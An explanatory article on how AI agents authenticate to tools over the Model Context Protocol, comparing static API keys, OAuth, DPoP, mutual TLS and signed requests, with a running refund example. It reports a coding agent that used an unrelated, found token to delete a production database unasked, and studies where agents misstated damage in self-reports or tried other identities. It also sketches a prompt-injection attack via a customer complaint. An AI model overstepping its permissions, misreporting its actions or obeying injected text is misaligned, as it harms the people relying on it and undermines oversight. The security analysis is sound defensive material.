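# Authentication and audit logging when AI agents call tools

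## How an AI agent reaches a tool, and where identity is checked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The working definition in *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) requires that the software connect to a language model, run a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and have tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command shell, a browser or a network service. For example, an agent with the right tool can issue a customer's refund, while a chatbot can only explain how to do it.

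Computer systems have long used authentication to establish who is making a request before acting on it, and audit logs to record what they did for later review. Agents make both harder because a request passes through several programs between the person who started it and the system that carries it out, and any of those programs can drop information about that person.

Authentication and audit logging both center on the tool call, a structured request by an agent for an outside program to do something, such as read a file, query a database or issue a refund. The model only produces text that names a tool and fills in the arguments, and the application around it turns that text into a request. Many agents send these requests in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. With the release of the current revision on 28 July 2026,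 the MCP project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### One refund, from request to payment

Suppose Ana works in customer support at an online shop and asks her assistant to refund order 1142. The shop has an MCP server with a refund tool, and that server calls a payment company's API (the interface through which one program uses another).

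A tool call involves four programs. Ana types into the MCP host, the application that contains or contacts the language model and holds the conversation. The host includes an MCP client, which sends tool calls. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a host creates a separate client for each server, and each client talks only to its own server. The MCP server offers the tools. The server calls the upstream service, here the payment company, which moves the money.

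The client can first ask the server for its list of tools. Each entry has a name, normally a description in ordinary language, and a schema for the arguments. The host shows these entries to the model together with Ana's request, and the model picks the refund tool and supplies the order number. The client then sends a message like this one:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
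  "params": {
    "name": "refund_order",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "1142" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "support-assistant", "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The format is JSON-RPC, a convention for asking another program to run a named procedure. The `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. The `_meta` block carries the protocol version, the client's optional features and, if the client sends one, a name.

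The message does not mention Ana. The only thing resembling an identity is "support-assistant", which any client could write. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes this field as self-reported, unverified and meant for display and debugging, and says servers should not rely on it for security decisions. The server also doesn't normally see what Ana typed, because MCP's design keeps the full conversation with the host and passes each server only the context it needs. This is sensible for privacy, but it leaves the best evidence of what Ana asked for on her side of the connection.

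When the server receives the call, it checks the arguments, finds the payment for order 1142 and sends a new request to the payment company in the format that company's API uses. The server then puts the payment company's answer in a response with the same `id` as the call. The client passes this response to the host, and the model generates a reply telling Ana that the refund has gone through.

If the payment company refuses the refund, perhaps because someone has already refunded the order, the server returns an error. The Model Context Protocol recommends showing such errors to the model so that it can adjust the arguments and try again. A server can also request more input, such as a confirmation from Ana. The client then repeats the call under a new `id` with her answer attached. One refund may therefore involve several messages, including failed calls.

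### Local and remote servers

The same JSON can reach the server in two quite different ways, and the difference decides where anyone checks identity.

A local server runs on Ana's computer. The Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) defines a transport in which the client launches the server as a subprocess, writes messages to its standard input, one per line, and reads replies from its standard output. The messages have no headers, so there is no customary place for a credential. The launch takes the place of authentication, since the server takes instructions from the program that started it. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly places such a server inside the host's trust boundary. The server also runs with the permissions of the user's account, as Canale and Soulis point out from MCP's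 documentation, so a careless or malicious local server can generally access whatever Ana's account can.

The local server still needs a credential for the payment company. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), stdio servers should not follow the protocol's authorization rules and should instead take credentials from the environment, meaning the settings that the operating system passes to a process when it starts. In Ana's case, the credential would probably be an API key that someone pasted into a configuration file.

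A client reaches a remote server over HTTP, sending each message as a separate request to a single address. Anyone who can reach that address can try to send a request, so the server, like any website with private accounts, needs a way to identify the sender. Authorization is nevertheless optional in MCP, even over HTTP. Servers that use HTTP "should" follow the authorization rules, which in standards language is a strong recommendation, not an obligation. If a server follows them, the client includes an access token, a credential issued by an authorization server, in an HTTP header of every request, outside the JSON message.

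The July 2026 revision removed the opening handshake and the session, and a server must not infer who is calling from an earlier message on the same connection. A server that protects its tools must therefore reject any request without a valid token, even if the previous request had one.

### Two hops, two credentials

The refund involves two connections, one from the MCP client to the MCP server and another from the MCP server to the payment company. If the MCP server is remote and follows the rules, each connection has its own credential, and different organisations may decide which credentials are valid. The shop's authorization server issues the token for the first connection, and the payment company decides what it will accept on the second.

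MCP forbids the server from forwarding the token it received to the upstream service. The server must check that the token names it as the audience, meaning the recipient for which the authorization server issued it, and must neither accept nor pass on any other token. The client's authenticated exchange therefore ends at the server, which begins a new one as the caller. Zhou and colleagues describe this double role in terms of OAuth, the web's usual framework for granting one application access to another, in which the server guards a resource from its own clients and is also a client asking the upstream service for access. They found this arrangement in 81 of the 119 remote servers they could test fully. It is clearly common, but the proportion may not hold for MCP servers in general, because all 119 used OAuth and let clients register automatically.

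Securing one hop does not secure the other. Suppose the shop secures the first hop. Ana signs in, her token expires within the hour, and the server checks it on each call. The server then calls the payment company with a single key that the whole shop shares. The payment company can't distinguish Ana's refund from one by any of her colleagues. Anyone who copies the key off the server can call the payment company directly and bypass the server's token check.

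The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. The server might hold a well-protected credential for the payment company, limited to refunds and renewed every few minutes, yet accept tool calls from any program that can reach its address. A stranger could then request refunds without stealing the credential, because the server would use it for them, and the payment company would see a properly authenticated request from the shop.

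MCP defines no credential check between client and server on the transport used for local servers. The only credential involved is the one the server presents to the upstream service.

### Who is calling, may they do this, and for whom?

People often confuse authentication, authorization and attribution. *Authentication* establishes who is calling. *Authorization* determines whether that caller may perform the requested action. *Attribution* establishes, usually afterwards, which agent acted, for which person and under which permission. For the refund, this means identifying the person on whose behalf the money was returned.

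MCP uses different HTTP status codes for authentication and authorization failures. A server must respond to an invalid or expired token with 401, which is labeled "Unauthorized" even though the failure is one of authentication. If the token is valid but lacks the necessary permissions, the server should return 403, "Forbidden". For example, Ana's assistant gets a 401 if her token has expired, and a 403 if the token only covers looking up orders and the assistant tries to do something else. After a 403, the assistant may ask for a token with wider permissions.

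No status code corresponds to attribution, and a call can succeed even if no one can attribute it. With the shared key, the payment company can authenticate the shop and confirm that it may issue refunds, but the key doesn't show that Ana was involved or that a language model, not a person, composed the request. The MCP server may have received Ana's token with the call, but only the host has the conversation.

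When an agent calls a tool, "who is calling?" has more than one correct answer. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the agent as configured with its instructions, tools and credentials, the particular running process, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. In the refund example, these are the language model under the assistant, the shop's support assistant, the copy of it that was running when Ana typed, and Ana's permission to issue refunds. A credential may prove one of these without proving the others. For example, proof that the request came from a particular process does not show whether someone changed the assistant's instructions the day before.

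### Why an agent is not an ordinary API client

Programs have called one another's APIs for decades, and most of the machinery above predates language models. But the developer of an ordinary program decides in advance which calls it can make and when, and a reviewer can find them in the code. An agent chooses its calls at run time. MCP describes its tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its understanding of the situation, which it forms partly from text written by strangers. If the customer's complaint about order 1142 contains a sentence telling the assistant to refund three other orders as well, the model may follow it as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. The extra refunds will carry the same valid credential as the one Ana wanted. Otsuka and colleagues note that verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will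 do. Agents also act fast, so a mistake can repeat many times before anyone looks. MCP's documentation recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but the protocol does not require any particular way of involving one.

How much this matters depends on what agents use their tools for. An agent that only reads can leak data or mislead its user, but it cannot send money to the wrong person. The best available figures come from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Stein collected public MCP servers from GitHub and from Smithery, a directory of such servers, and after filtering had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. A language model sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent, for instance by editing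 a file or sending an email. Fourteen people each labelled 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use. Among servers published by registered companies, they rose from 21% to 71%. Stein attributes the shift mainly to general-purpose tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer, not to narrow ones like Ana's refund tool.

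Canale and Soulis, among others, repeat the 27% and 65% as shares of "usage". Stein uses that word too, but counted downloads. The two main public registries for JavaScript and Python packages had figures for 3,854 of the servers, and the calculation treats each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. Downloading a server with nine action tools and one reading tool therefore adds nine uses to the action total and one to the reading total, even if the server's owner only ever reads. Remote servers, which need no download, are mostly missing. Stein accepts that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out rather than what runs in routine production. The direction of the change is credible, especially since the companies' own servers show it too. But the 65% is not the share of tool calls that change something, which nobody has measured on this scale.

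Payments are still a small part of agents' tool use, but a growing one. Stein found 47 public MCP servers that could execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

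## What a static API key proves and what it leaves open

A static API key is a bearer credential, a string of characters that a service issues to a customer and then accepts from anyone who sends it. It is static because it keeps working until someone revokes or replaces it, long after the task that needed it is over. GitHub calls its version a personal access token, and a database connection string that contains a password behaves the same way. Some services let the customer set an expiry date, but a key that lasts a year is still effectively static if the task takes a minute.

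### The refund with a key

Suppose the shop created one key on the payment company's website and pasted it into the settings of its MCP server. When Ana's assistant calls the refund tool for order 1142, the server finds the payment and sends the payment company a request like this:

```http
POST /v1/refunds HTTP/1.1
Host: api.payments.example
Authorization: Bearer EXAMPLE-KEY-7Qd2x9
Content-Type: application/json

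{ "payment": "pay_88213", "amount": 4900 }
```

The payment company looks up the key, finds the shop's account, checks that the key's permissions include refunds and moves the money. The lookup proves that the sender had a copy of the key. The company then infers that the sender is the shop, which is reliable only as long as nobody else has a copy.

The key still doesn't show which agent called or whether Ana asked. It also doesn't limit the sender to order 1142. The request body names one payment, but the key would work just as well for order 1143 or every order that month. The server could add Ana's name in a comment field, but anyone else with the key could write her name there too.

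The server normally sends the same key with every refund request. *Threat Research* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025), a study by the identity company Okta, reports that when Microsoft's Copilot connects to a security product that uses an API key, it puts that key in the header of every HTTP request. Checking the key each time doesn't make authentication strong, because the payment company sees the same evidence on every request, and a thief with a copy of the key would pass every check. Stronger evidence requires a different credential, such as a token that expires within minutes or a new signature for each request.

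### Lifetime, scope, audience, holder and revocation

The refund takes seconds, but the key may stay valid for years, and throughout that time a forgotten copy in an old backup works as well as the original. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for binding agents' credentials to hardware, cites a survey of public GitHub repositories that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files. Of these, 2,117 were valid, and anyone who found one could have used it. The rest were invalid, perhaps because someone had revoked them or because they were never real keys.

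A key's scope limits what its holder can do, but some services don't offer a choice of scope. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, explains that anyone with a connection string for Prisma Postgres, a hosted database, can read and write all of it, because the product has no read-only credentials and none limited to selected tables. An agent that only needs to count orders could also delete them.

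A key usually has no stated audience, so it works in any system that recognises it. The shop's payment key is useless at a bank because the bank has no record of it. Inside one organisation, though, several systems may accept the same key, including some it was never meant for. This happened in October 2026 at Railway, a company that hosts other companies' applications. Railway's own account, *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), describes how an attacker stole a credential that its build servers used for jobs such as uploading finished builds. Railway intended it only for those jobs, but the internal system that scheduled builds also accepted it and treated the attacker as a trusted client. The attacker could then read stored records of other builds, including some of the secrets that customers had supplied. The credential belonged to Railway's machines, but an agent's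 key can fail in the same way.

A static API key also isn't tied to its rightful holder. Later in the same attack, the intruder decrypted customers' environment variables in up to 1.85% of Railway's workspaces, or about 100,000. Cooper and colleagues believe the aim was to find keys for AI providers and sell them. Railway estimated the unauthorised usage at US$740,000, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. The article also reports that Wiz, a security company, traced two stolen keys to a breach at another platform. Attackers had used one key to make about 800,000 calls to Amazon's AI service and the other to make about 1.7 million. Each call came with a valid key, so authentication alone gave Amazon no reason to refuse it.

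A stolen key has to be revoked, but someone first has to notice the theft. At 07:28 UTC, Railway's attacker first exploited the flaw that exposed the build credential. An alert reached the engineer on call at 13:58, and Railway revoked the credential at 17:28, ten hours after the exploit. A small company with nobody on call could easily take longer.

Replacing a key is also different from revoking it. Datta warns that creating a new connection string leaves the old one working. menow.fr's *Railway : vos clés AWS et Google Cloud nécessitent aussi des vérifications*, on Railway's advice to customers after the attack, adds that developers may have copied the same key to a laptop or an automated build. Updating the key in only one place may break the others or leave an old copy in use. At Google Cloud, disabling a key stops new logins, but short-lived tokens already obtained with it can work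 for up to another hour. Keys can also be deleted unintentionally. Winterford and colleagues note that when a company deletes the account of the employee who created a key, the key is often deleted too, and any integration that depended on it stops working.

### Where keys end up

A local MCP server usually gets its key from a configuration file when it starts. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in April 2025, reported that many MCP tools kept long-term keys there in plain text. The examples included official servers for GitLab, Google Maps and the Postgres database. On macOS, Anthropic's Claude Desktop stored its MCP settings in a file whose permissions let any account on the computer read it.

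Some tools had users type the key into the chat so that the model could pass it to the server. This puts the key into the model's context, and Trail of Bits had shown earlier that a malicious MCP server could steal the conversation history. The host may also log the conversation, and the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf kept such logs in files that other accounts could read. A community-built server for the design tool Figma had both problems, since it took the key through a tool call and saved it to a file. On some systems, other accounts could also overwrite that file, so an attacker could replace the user's key with their own and wait for the user's designs to arrive in the attacker's account.

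Environment variables are only a little safer. A program normally passes them on to the programs it starts, so a key meant for one server can reach others that don't need it. Running the server in a container doesn't hide the key, because anyone allowed to inspect the container's settings can read it. If a server takes its key as a command-line argument, the user may type it into a terminal, and most shells save commands to a history file. Backup software copies many of these files elsewhere. Winterford and colleagues also point out that common password-stealing malware for Windows and macOS already searches the folders where AI applications keep their settings.

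Two months after the Trail of Bits post, Winterford and colleagues checked the default configuration files of Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code, and found the same permissions. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, then analysed 19,402 MCP servers for the security company Trend Micro. They found that 48% recommended supplying secrets through a `.env` file, an ordinary text file of environment variables. They also found no way to make Claude Desktop fetch a key from the operating system's encrypted credential store, so they wrote a script to do it.

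This describes software from 2025, and vendors may have tightened file permissions since. Some vendors now offer remote servers that users connect to by signing in through a browser instead of pasting a key into a file. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, launched one in 2025, and Railway has one too.

Stricter file permissions would keep out other accounts, but a program running under Ana's own account, whether malware or the agent itself, could still open the file. This is why Trail of Bits recommends the operating system's credential store even over a file that only its owner can read. GitHub's command-line tool uses that store by default. Even with a credential store, the server needs the key in readable form, so Oliveira and Fiser's script decrypts it and passes it on as an environment variable.

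### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry), a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, which was hosted by Railway. Car rental firms use PocketOS's software to run reservations and payments. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab described it for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both accounts agree on the main facts and include the same API call.

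The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes that it was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a Railway volume (a unit of storage). It searched for a credential and found a Railway API token, which Crane had created to add and remove web domains, in a file unrelated to its task. The agent sent the token in an HTTP request with the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. Railway's API accepted the token and immediately deleted the volume, which turned out to hold the production data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

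The next day, customers came to collect cars for which the rental firms no longer had bookings. Crane believed the backups stored with the volume were gone too, and restored a three-month-old copy. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Abdelwahab says that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate copies off site.

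Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so "every token is effectively root". Abdelwahab replies that the right scope existed. Railway had tokens for a whole account, for a workspace, and for a single project or one environment within it, and PocketOS's token was the broadest kind. He concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious.

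Abdelwahab's list answers Crane's points about environments and resources, but not the one about operations, because none of the three tokens Abdelwahab describes is restricted to managing domains. The only option he describes with more detailed permissions is OAuth, which Railway designed for third-party applications. If the domains belonged to PocketOS's live service, even the narrowest suitable token would have covered the production environment and might well have been able to delete the volume.

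The token's scope allowed a domain-management credential to destroy a database, but it doesn't explain why the agent tried to delete anything. Nobody had asked the agent to do that or given it that token for the task. It also didn't check which environment the volume belonged to before acting. These would have been failures of judgement even if Railway had refused the request.

Crane relies heavily on what he calls the agent's confession, a reply in which it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. That reply is weaker evidence than the agent's actions, because a model asked to explain a choice generates new text that may not match how it made the choice. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), an experiment with small open models, found that the agents' reports left out or misstated damage in 172 of 739 cases. The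 rate could be quite different for a model like Opus 4.6, but an agent's own report is not a dependable record of what happened.

The API's design was a third cause. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, while the API allowed none. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a customer wrote on Railway's forum, in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that they had deleted the wrong volume and lost their production data. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The customer described the deletion as their own mistake, so this kind of loss can happen without bad judgement by an AI agent. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

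Changing any one of the three would probably have prevented the loss or made it easy to reverse. A staging-only token should have produced an error. A more careful agent would have stopped and asked. With the 48-hour delay, PocketOS could have undone the deletion that afternoon. The agent's judgement is the hardest of the three to guarantee. PocketOS and Cursor both had written rules against destructive actions, but as *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) notes, nothing technically enforced the boundary around production.

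### Should agents have static keys at all?

The case against static API keys rests on four claims: agents expose the keys they hold, keys remain valid after a task ends, keys permit more than the task requires, and calls made with a shared key can't be attributed to a particular caller.

The claim that agents expose the keys they hold is most convincing for agents with a command shell and access to files. Such an agent can read any key its user can read, and a prompt injection might make it send that key elsewhere. *Agent Authenticator* adds that safeguards running inside the agent are weak protection, because text that subverts the agent can subvert them too.

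It is less clear how often agents look for other credentials. In the database experiment, agents tried some other identity in 127 of 288 runs. The researchers had also planted an administrator's credential, but no agent saw it, so we can't tell whether an agent would have used it. The best way to protect keys here is to keep them in a credential store and give the agent only keys whose loss would be tolerable. This helps against malware that searches files, but less against an agent that can run commands as the user.

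Rotation is the usual remedy for keys that outlive their tasks. If the shop replaces its payment key every night, a stolen copy stops working within a day. Winterford and colleagues, who are critical of static keys overall, grant that they are better than passwords because administrators can often set them to expire and can revoke one without disabling the account behind it. But rotation doesn't prevent misuse while the key is valid, and the PocketOS agent needed only nine seconds. Rotation is also laborious when copies of the key are stored in many places. If the shop automates rotation and replaces the key every hour, it is more or less using short-lived tokens instead of static keys.

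Narrow scope is the strongest defence, because it limits the damage whether a thief or a confused agent is using the key. A key that can issue refunds but can't change bank details or export customer records is much safer than one with full access. But the service has to offer such keys and a busy developer has to choose them, and the PocketOS token shows how that choice can fail to happen. Even a refund-only key allows every refund, although Ana wanted only one. Moving from keys to OAuth doesn't by itself make permissions fit the task. In the remote MCP servers that Winterford and colleagues assessed, agents that connected through OAuth received all the access of the user who had authorised them.

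With a separate key for each agent, the payment company can distinguish the support assistant from the accounting script, and the shop can revoke one key without stopping the other agent. This takes little effort and is worth doing. But the payment company still can't tell whether a request came from the assistant or from someone who copied its key, or whether Ana or a colleague was using the assistant. Abdelwahab says that Railway's API treated the PocketOS agent's request just as it would have treated one from a person's command line or an automated build.

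Defenders of keys can also reply that much of this doesn't matter for small internal jobs. An agent that looks up meeting rooms with a read-only key can do little harm, and an authorization server would be one more system to run and misconfigure. Many upstream services don't support OAuth anyway, so the practical alternative to a key is often no integration. This is a good argument when the stakes are low, but people can misjudge them. A key for an AI provider may look harmless because it gives no access to customer records or production systems, yet thieves ran up hundreds of thousands of dollars in charges with the ones they took from Railway's customers. It is better to judge a key by the worst thing anyone could do with it before someone revokes it than by the agent's intended task.

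## What makes authentication of each request strong

OAuth, the framework that MCP adopted for remote servers, avoids several weaknesses of the static key. Ana approves the access herself, and an authorization server issues her assistant an access token. The token can expire within the hour and names the one server that should accept it. But it is normally still a bearer credential, so anyone who copies it can use it until it expires. Other methods tie a token to its holder or sign each message individually, but MCP has no finished specification for them.

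### The refund with OAuth

Suppose the shop's MCP server is remote and follows the authorization rules, and Ana's assistant has never connected to it before. The assistant's MCP client sends the refund call for order 1142 without a token, and the server refuses it:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer resource_metadata="https://mcp.shop.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
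                         scope="refunds:write"
```

The `scope` value names the permission this call needs. The other value is the address of a short document about the server, which lists the authorization servers whose tokens the server accepts. The client fetches this document, picks one of those authorization servers and fetches its metadata, which gives the addresses for signing in and obtaining tokens. The metadata also contains an issuer identifier, a web address that serves as the authorization server's name, and the client stores it for a later check. This discovery process lets a client connect to a server that its developer has never heard of.

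The client also needs a client ID so the authorization server can recognise it. The Model Context Protocol allows three ways to get one. One is pre-registration, in which the assistant's developer and the shop arrange the ID in advance. This gives the shop good reason to trust the ID, but it doesn't work for thousands of clients and servers whose developers have never been in contact.

With *Dynamic Client Registration*, the client sends a description of itself to the authorization server, which immediately creates an ID for it. Nobody has to register the client in advance, but a malicious program can also describe itself as "support-assistant" and register under that name.

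A *Client ID Metadata Document* is a JSON file that the client's developer publishes at an HTTPS address, and that address is the client ID. The authorization server fetches the file to learn the client's name and where the server may send Ana's browser after she signs in. Only someone who controls the web domain can publish the file, so it is better evidence of the client's identity than a name anyone can type.

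A client ID is weaker evidence for desktop applications. The authorization server usually sends the browser back to them at `localhost`, meaning the user's own computer, and another program on that computer could present the same client ID and listen at the same address. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* states that client ID metadata documents can't prevent this by themselves. It requires the authorization server to show Ana the hostname it will send her browser to, but she is unlikely to learn much from "localhost".

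The client opens the authorization server's sign-in page in Ana's browser. The link includes the client ID, the requested scope, the return address and a `resource` parameter that names the shop's MCP server. Ana signs in on that page, so the assistant never receives her password. She sees which client is requesting which permissions, and approves. The authorization server then sends her browser back to the client with an authorization code, a temporary string that the client can exchange for a token.

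Because the code travels through the browser, another program might intercept it. *Proof Key for Code Exchange* (PKCE) makes an intercepted code useless. Before opening the browser, the client generates a random string, the verifier, and computes a challenge from it:

```text
challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))
```

SHA-256 is a hash function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The client puts the challenge in the sign-in link and keeps the verifier secret. When it later exchanges the code for a token, it sends the verifier directly to the authorization server, which hashes it and compares the result with the challenge. Someone who has seen only the code and the challenge can't produce the verifier. MCP clients must use PKCE and must refuse to continue if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for it. PKCE protects the code but not the token.

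Before the exchange, the client also checks who issued the code. A client that connects to many MCP servers deals with many authorization servers, one of which may be hostile. In a mix-up attack, the hostile server tricks the client into sending it a code issued by an honest server. The honest server can prevent this by including its issuer identifier, `iss`, when it returns the code. The client compares `iss` with the identifier it stored earlier and stops if they differ. Under the July 2026 rules, clients must make this comparison whenever `iss` is present, but authorization servers only "should" send it. If the honest server leaves it out and the hostile server's metadata doesn't list `iss` as supported, the client proceeds and the attack can still work.

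The client then sends the code, the verifier and the `resource` parameter to the authorization server and receives an access token. Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, which are signed blocks of JSON. Ana's might contain the following:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "aud": "https://mcp.shop.example",
  "scope": "orders:read refunds:write",
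  "iat": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791370800
}
```

The token identifies Ana (`sub`), the client, the audience (`aud`) and the permissions, and it expires 3,600 seconds after it is issued. It doesn't include order 1142. Some authorization servers issue a random string instead, and the MCP server then has to query the authorization server for the information the string represents.

Finally, the client repeats the refund call with the token in a header:

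```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mcp.shop.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOiJFUzI1NiIs...
Content-Type: application/json
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: refund_order
```

The server checks the token's signature, issuer, expiry, audience and scope, and then makes the refund.

If the scope is too narrow, the server's 403 response includes the missing permission. Under MCP, clients should then request it along with all the permissions they requested before. This saves Ana from approving the same things repeatedly, but permissions build up. An assistant that needed to issue one refund in the morning may still have permission to issue refunds in the afternoon, when its only task is to look up orders.

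The client may also receive a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking Ana. This makes it much more useful to a thief than an access token that expires within the hour. MCP therefore requires authorization servers to regularly replace the refresh tokens of clients that have no secret of their own, such as most desktop applications.

All of this assumes that Ana is at a browser. The August roadmap announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) acknowledges that callers are increasingly agents running in the cloud for someone who isn't present. An official extension, OAuth Client Credentials, lets such an agent get a token without user interaction. But that token identifies the client, not Ana, so it gives the server no more information about her than a key would.

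### Four properties that people run together

People who recommend "per-request authentication" may mean any of four properties: the server checks the credential on every request, the credential expires soon, it is valid at only one server, or it is tied to its holder or to one particular message. A system can have any of these without the others, and each stops a different attack.

Checking credentials on every request prevents a caller from authenticating once and then sending later requests with no credential, or with someone else's. But a static API key provides the same protection if the client sends it with each request.

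Short token lifetimes limit how long a stolen token works. WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026), a guide from a company that sells authentication services, describes the tokens in MCP's flow as short-lived. However, MCP only recommends short lifetimes and sets no maximum. The operator of the authorization server chooses the lifetime, and a token that lasts a month would still comply with MCP.

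Restricting a token to one server matters because a client that uses a bearer token gives the server a copy of it. Suppose Ana also connects her assistant to a translation server that turns out to be malicious. Without an audience check, that server could take the token it receives and try it at the shop.

For this check to work, the client has to name the intended server in the `resource` parameter, the authorization server has to write that name into the token, and the MCP server has to compare it with its own address. MCP requires the client and the MCP server to do their parts, and the client must send the parameter even if the authorization server doesn't support it. If the authorization server ignores the parameter, the MCP server must confirm in another way that the token is meant for it, or reject the token.

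Fett, Campbell and colleagues write in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, the internet standard RFC 9449, that restricting tokens to specific audiences has proved too cumbersome for many deployments and that tying a token to its holder is more robust. MCP's requirement partly addresses this because developers no longer have to decide whether to restrict tokens. But an audience check still doesn't help if someone steals a token issued for the shop and uses it there.

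### Tying a credential to its holder or to a message

With DPoP, the client generates a pair of keys and never sends the private one. When it requests a token, it signs a small proof with the private key, and the authorization server records a hash of the matching public key in the token. From then on, the client must send a new proof with each request. For Ana's refund, the signed content of the proof would look like this:

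```json
{
  "jti": "kP4w-9sZtQ2mXc7A",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://mcp.shop.example/mcp",
  "iat": 1791367260,
  "ath": "(hash of Ana's access token)"
}
```

`jti` is an identifier that should be unique to each proof, `htm` and `htu` are the request's HTTP method and address, and `iat` is the time the proof was created. The server verifies the signature, confirms that the public key matches the one in the token, and compares the other values with the request. The malicious translation server could still copy a token, but it couldn't produce a proof for the shop.

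The proof doesn't include the order number, because DPoP does not sign the body of a request. Fett and colleagues left the body out because programs that relay an HTTP message can change its form slightly, which makes signatures over whole messages fragile, and because HTTPS already protects the body in transit.

The omission matters more for MCP than for an ordinary API. Many APIs have one address for reading orders and another for issuing refunds, so a DPoP proof for the first wouldn't work for the second. In MCP, every tool call is a POST to the same address, so a proof the client made for an order lookup would also work for a refund.

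To exploit this, an attacker would need to control a point where the HTTPS connection ends, such as a proxy in front of the shop's server. The proxy could change 1142 to 1143 and pass the request on, and the proof would still be valid. The server must reject a request if MCP's `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers disagree with the body, but this check wouldn't reveal the change because the headers contain only the type of request and the name of the tool. The proxy could rewrite the headers anyway.

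A thief might also capture a proof together with its token and send both again. Servers should accept a proof only for seconds or minutes, and they can record each `jti` and reject repeats. Fett and colleagues warn that this may not be feasible when several servers behind one address share no data. MCP has just moved in that direction, since the release candidate for its July revision lets any copy of a server handle any request without a shared session store (Model Context Protocol, 2026). To enforce single use of DPoP proofs, the shop would need to share a record of used identifiers among those copies.

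Someone who controls the client can also sign proofs in advance, with future timestamps, and use them on another machine. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who does this to get around the bank's audit controls. The server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value supplied by the server. Without that value, the server can confirm only that the sender has a proof, not that the sender has the key.

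*Mutual TLS*, which RFC 8705 adapts for OAuth, does something similar within the encrypted connection. HTTPS normally authenticates only the server. With mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. *Sender constraint*, from the documentation of the software library go-oidc-provider, explains that the authorization server ties the token to a hash of that certificate. The client proves possession once per connection instead of once per request. A proxy can't secretly insert itself into the connection, because it doesn't have the client's key. But many companies end the connection at their own load balancer, and the MCP server then has to trust what the load balancer reports about the certificate.

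A third approach is to sign the request itself. RFC 9421 defines signatures for HTTP messages and lets the sender choose which parts to cover. To cover the order number, the client adds a header with a digest (a hash) of the body and signs that header. The server must verify the signature and also recompute the digest, because the signature stays valid if someone changes only the body.

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, authenticates requests with its own signing scheme, Signature Version 4 (SigV4). The signature normally covers the method, address, selected headers and a hash of the body. AWS and the customer both compute the same signature from a secret they share. The secret isn't sent with the request, so someone who reads a log of requests can't recover it.

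The table compares what happens when a thief copies each credential from a request or log, and whether the credential reveals changes made to the arguments after the client sends them. HTTPS detects changes in transit in every row, so the last column covers changes made by a proxy or other program where the HTTPS connection ends.

| Credential | What the thief can do | Does it reveal altered arguments? |
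|---|---|---|
| Static API key | Make any call that the key permits until someone revokes it | No |
| OAuth bearer token | Make any call within the token's scope, at the server it names, until it expires | No |
| Token with DPoP | Nothing with the token alone. With a recent proof as well, send a request before the proof expires, unless the server rejects repeats | No, because the proof leaves out the body |
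| Token with mutual TLS | Nothing without the private key for the client's certificate | Only if the TLS connection runs directly from client to server |
| Signed request (RFC 9421 with a body digest, or AWS SigV4) | Repeat the same request unchanged until the signature expires, unless the server rejects repeats | Yes, if the signature covers the digest and the server checks it |

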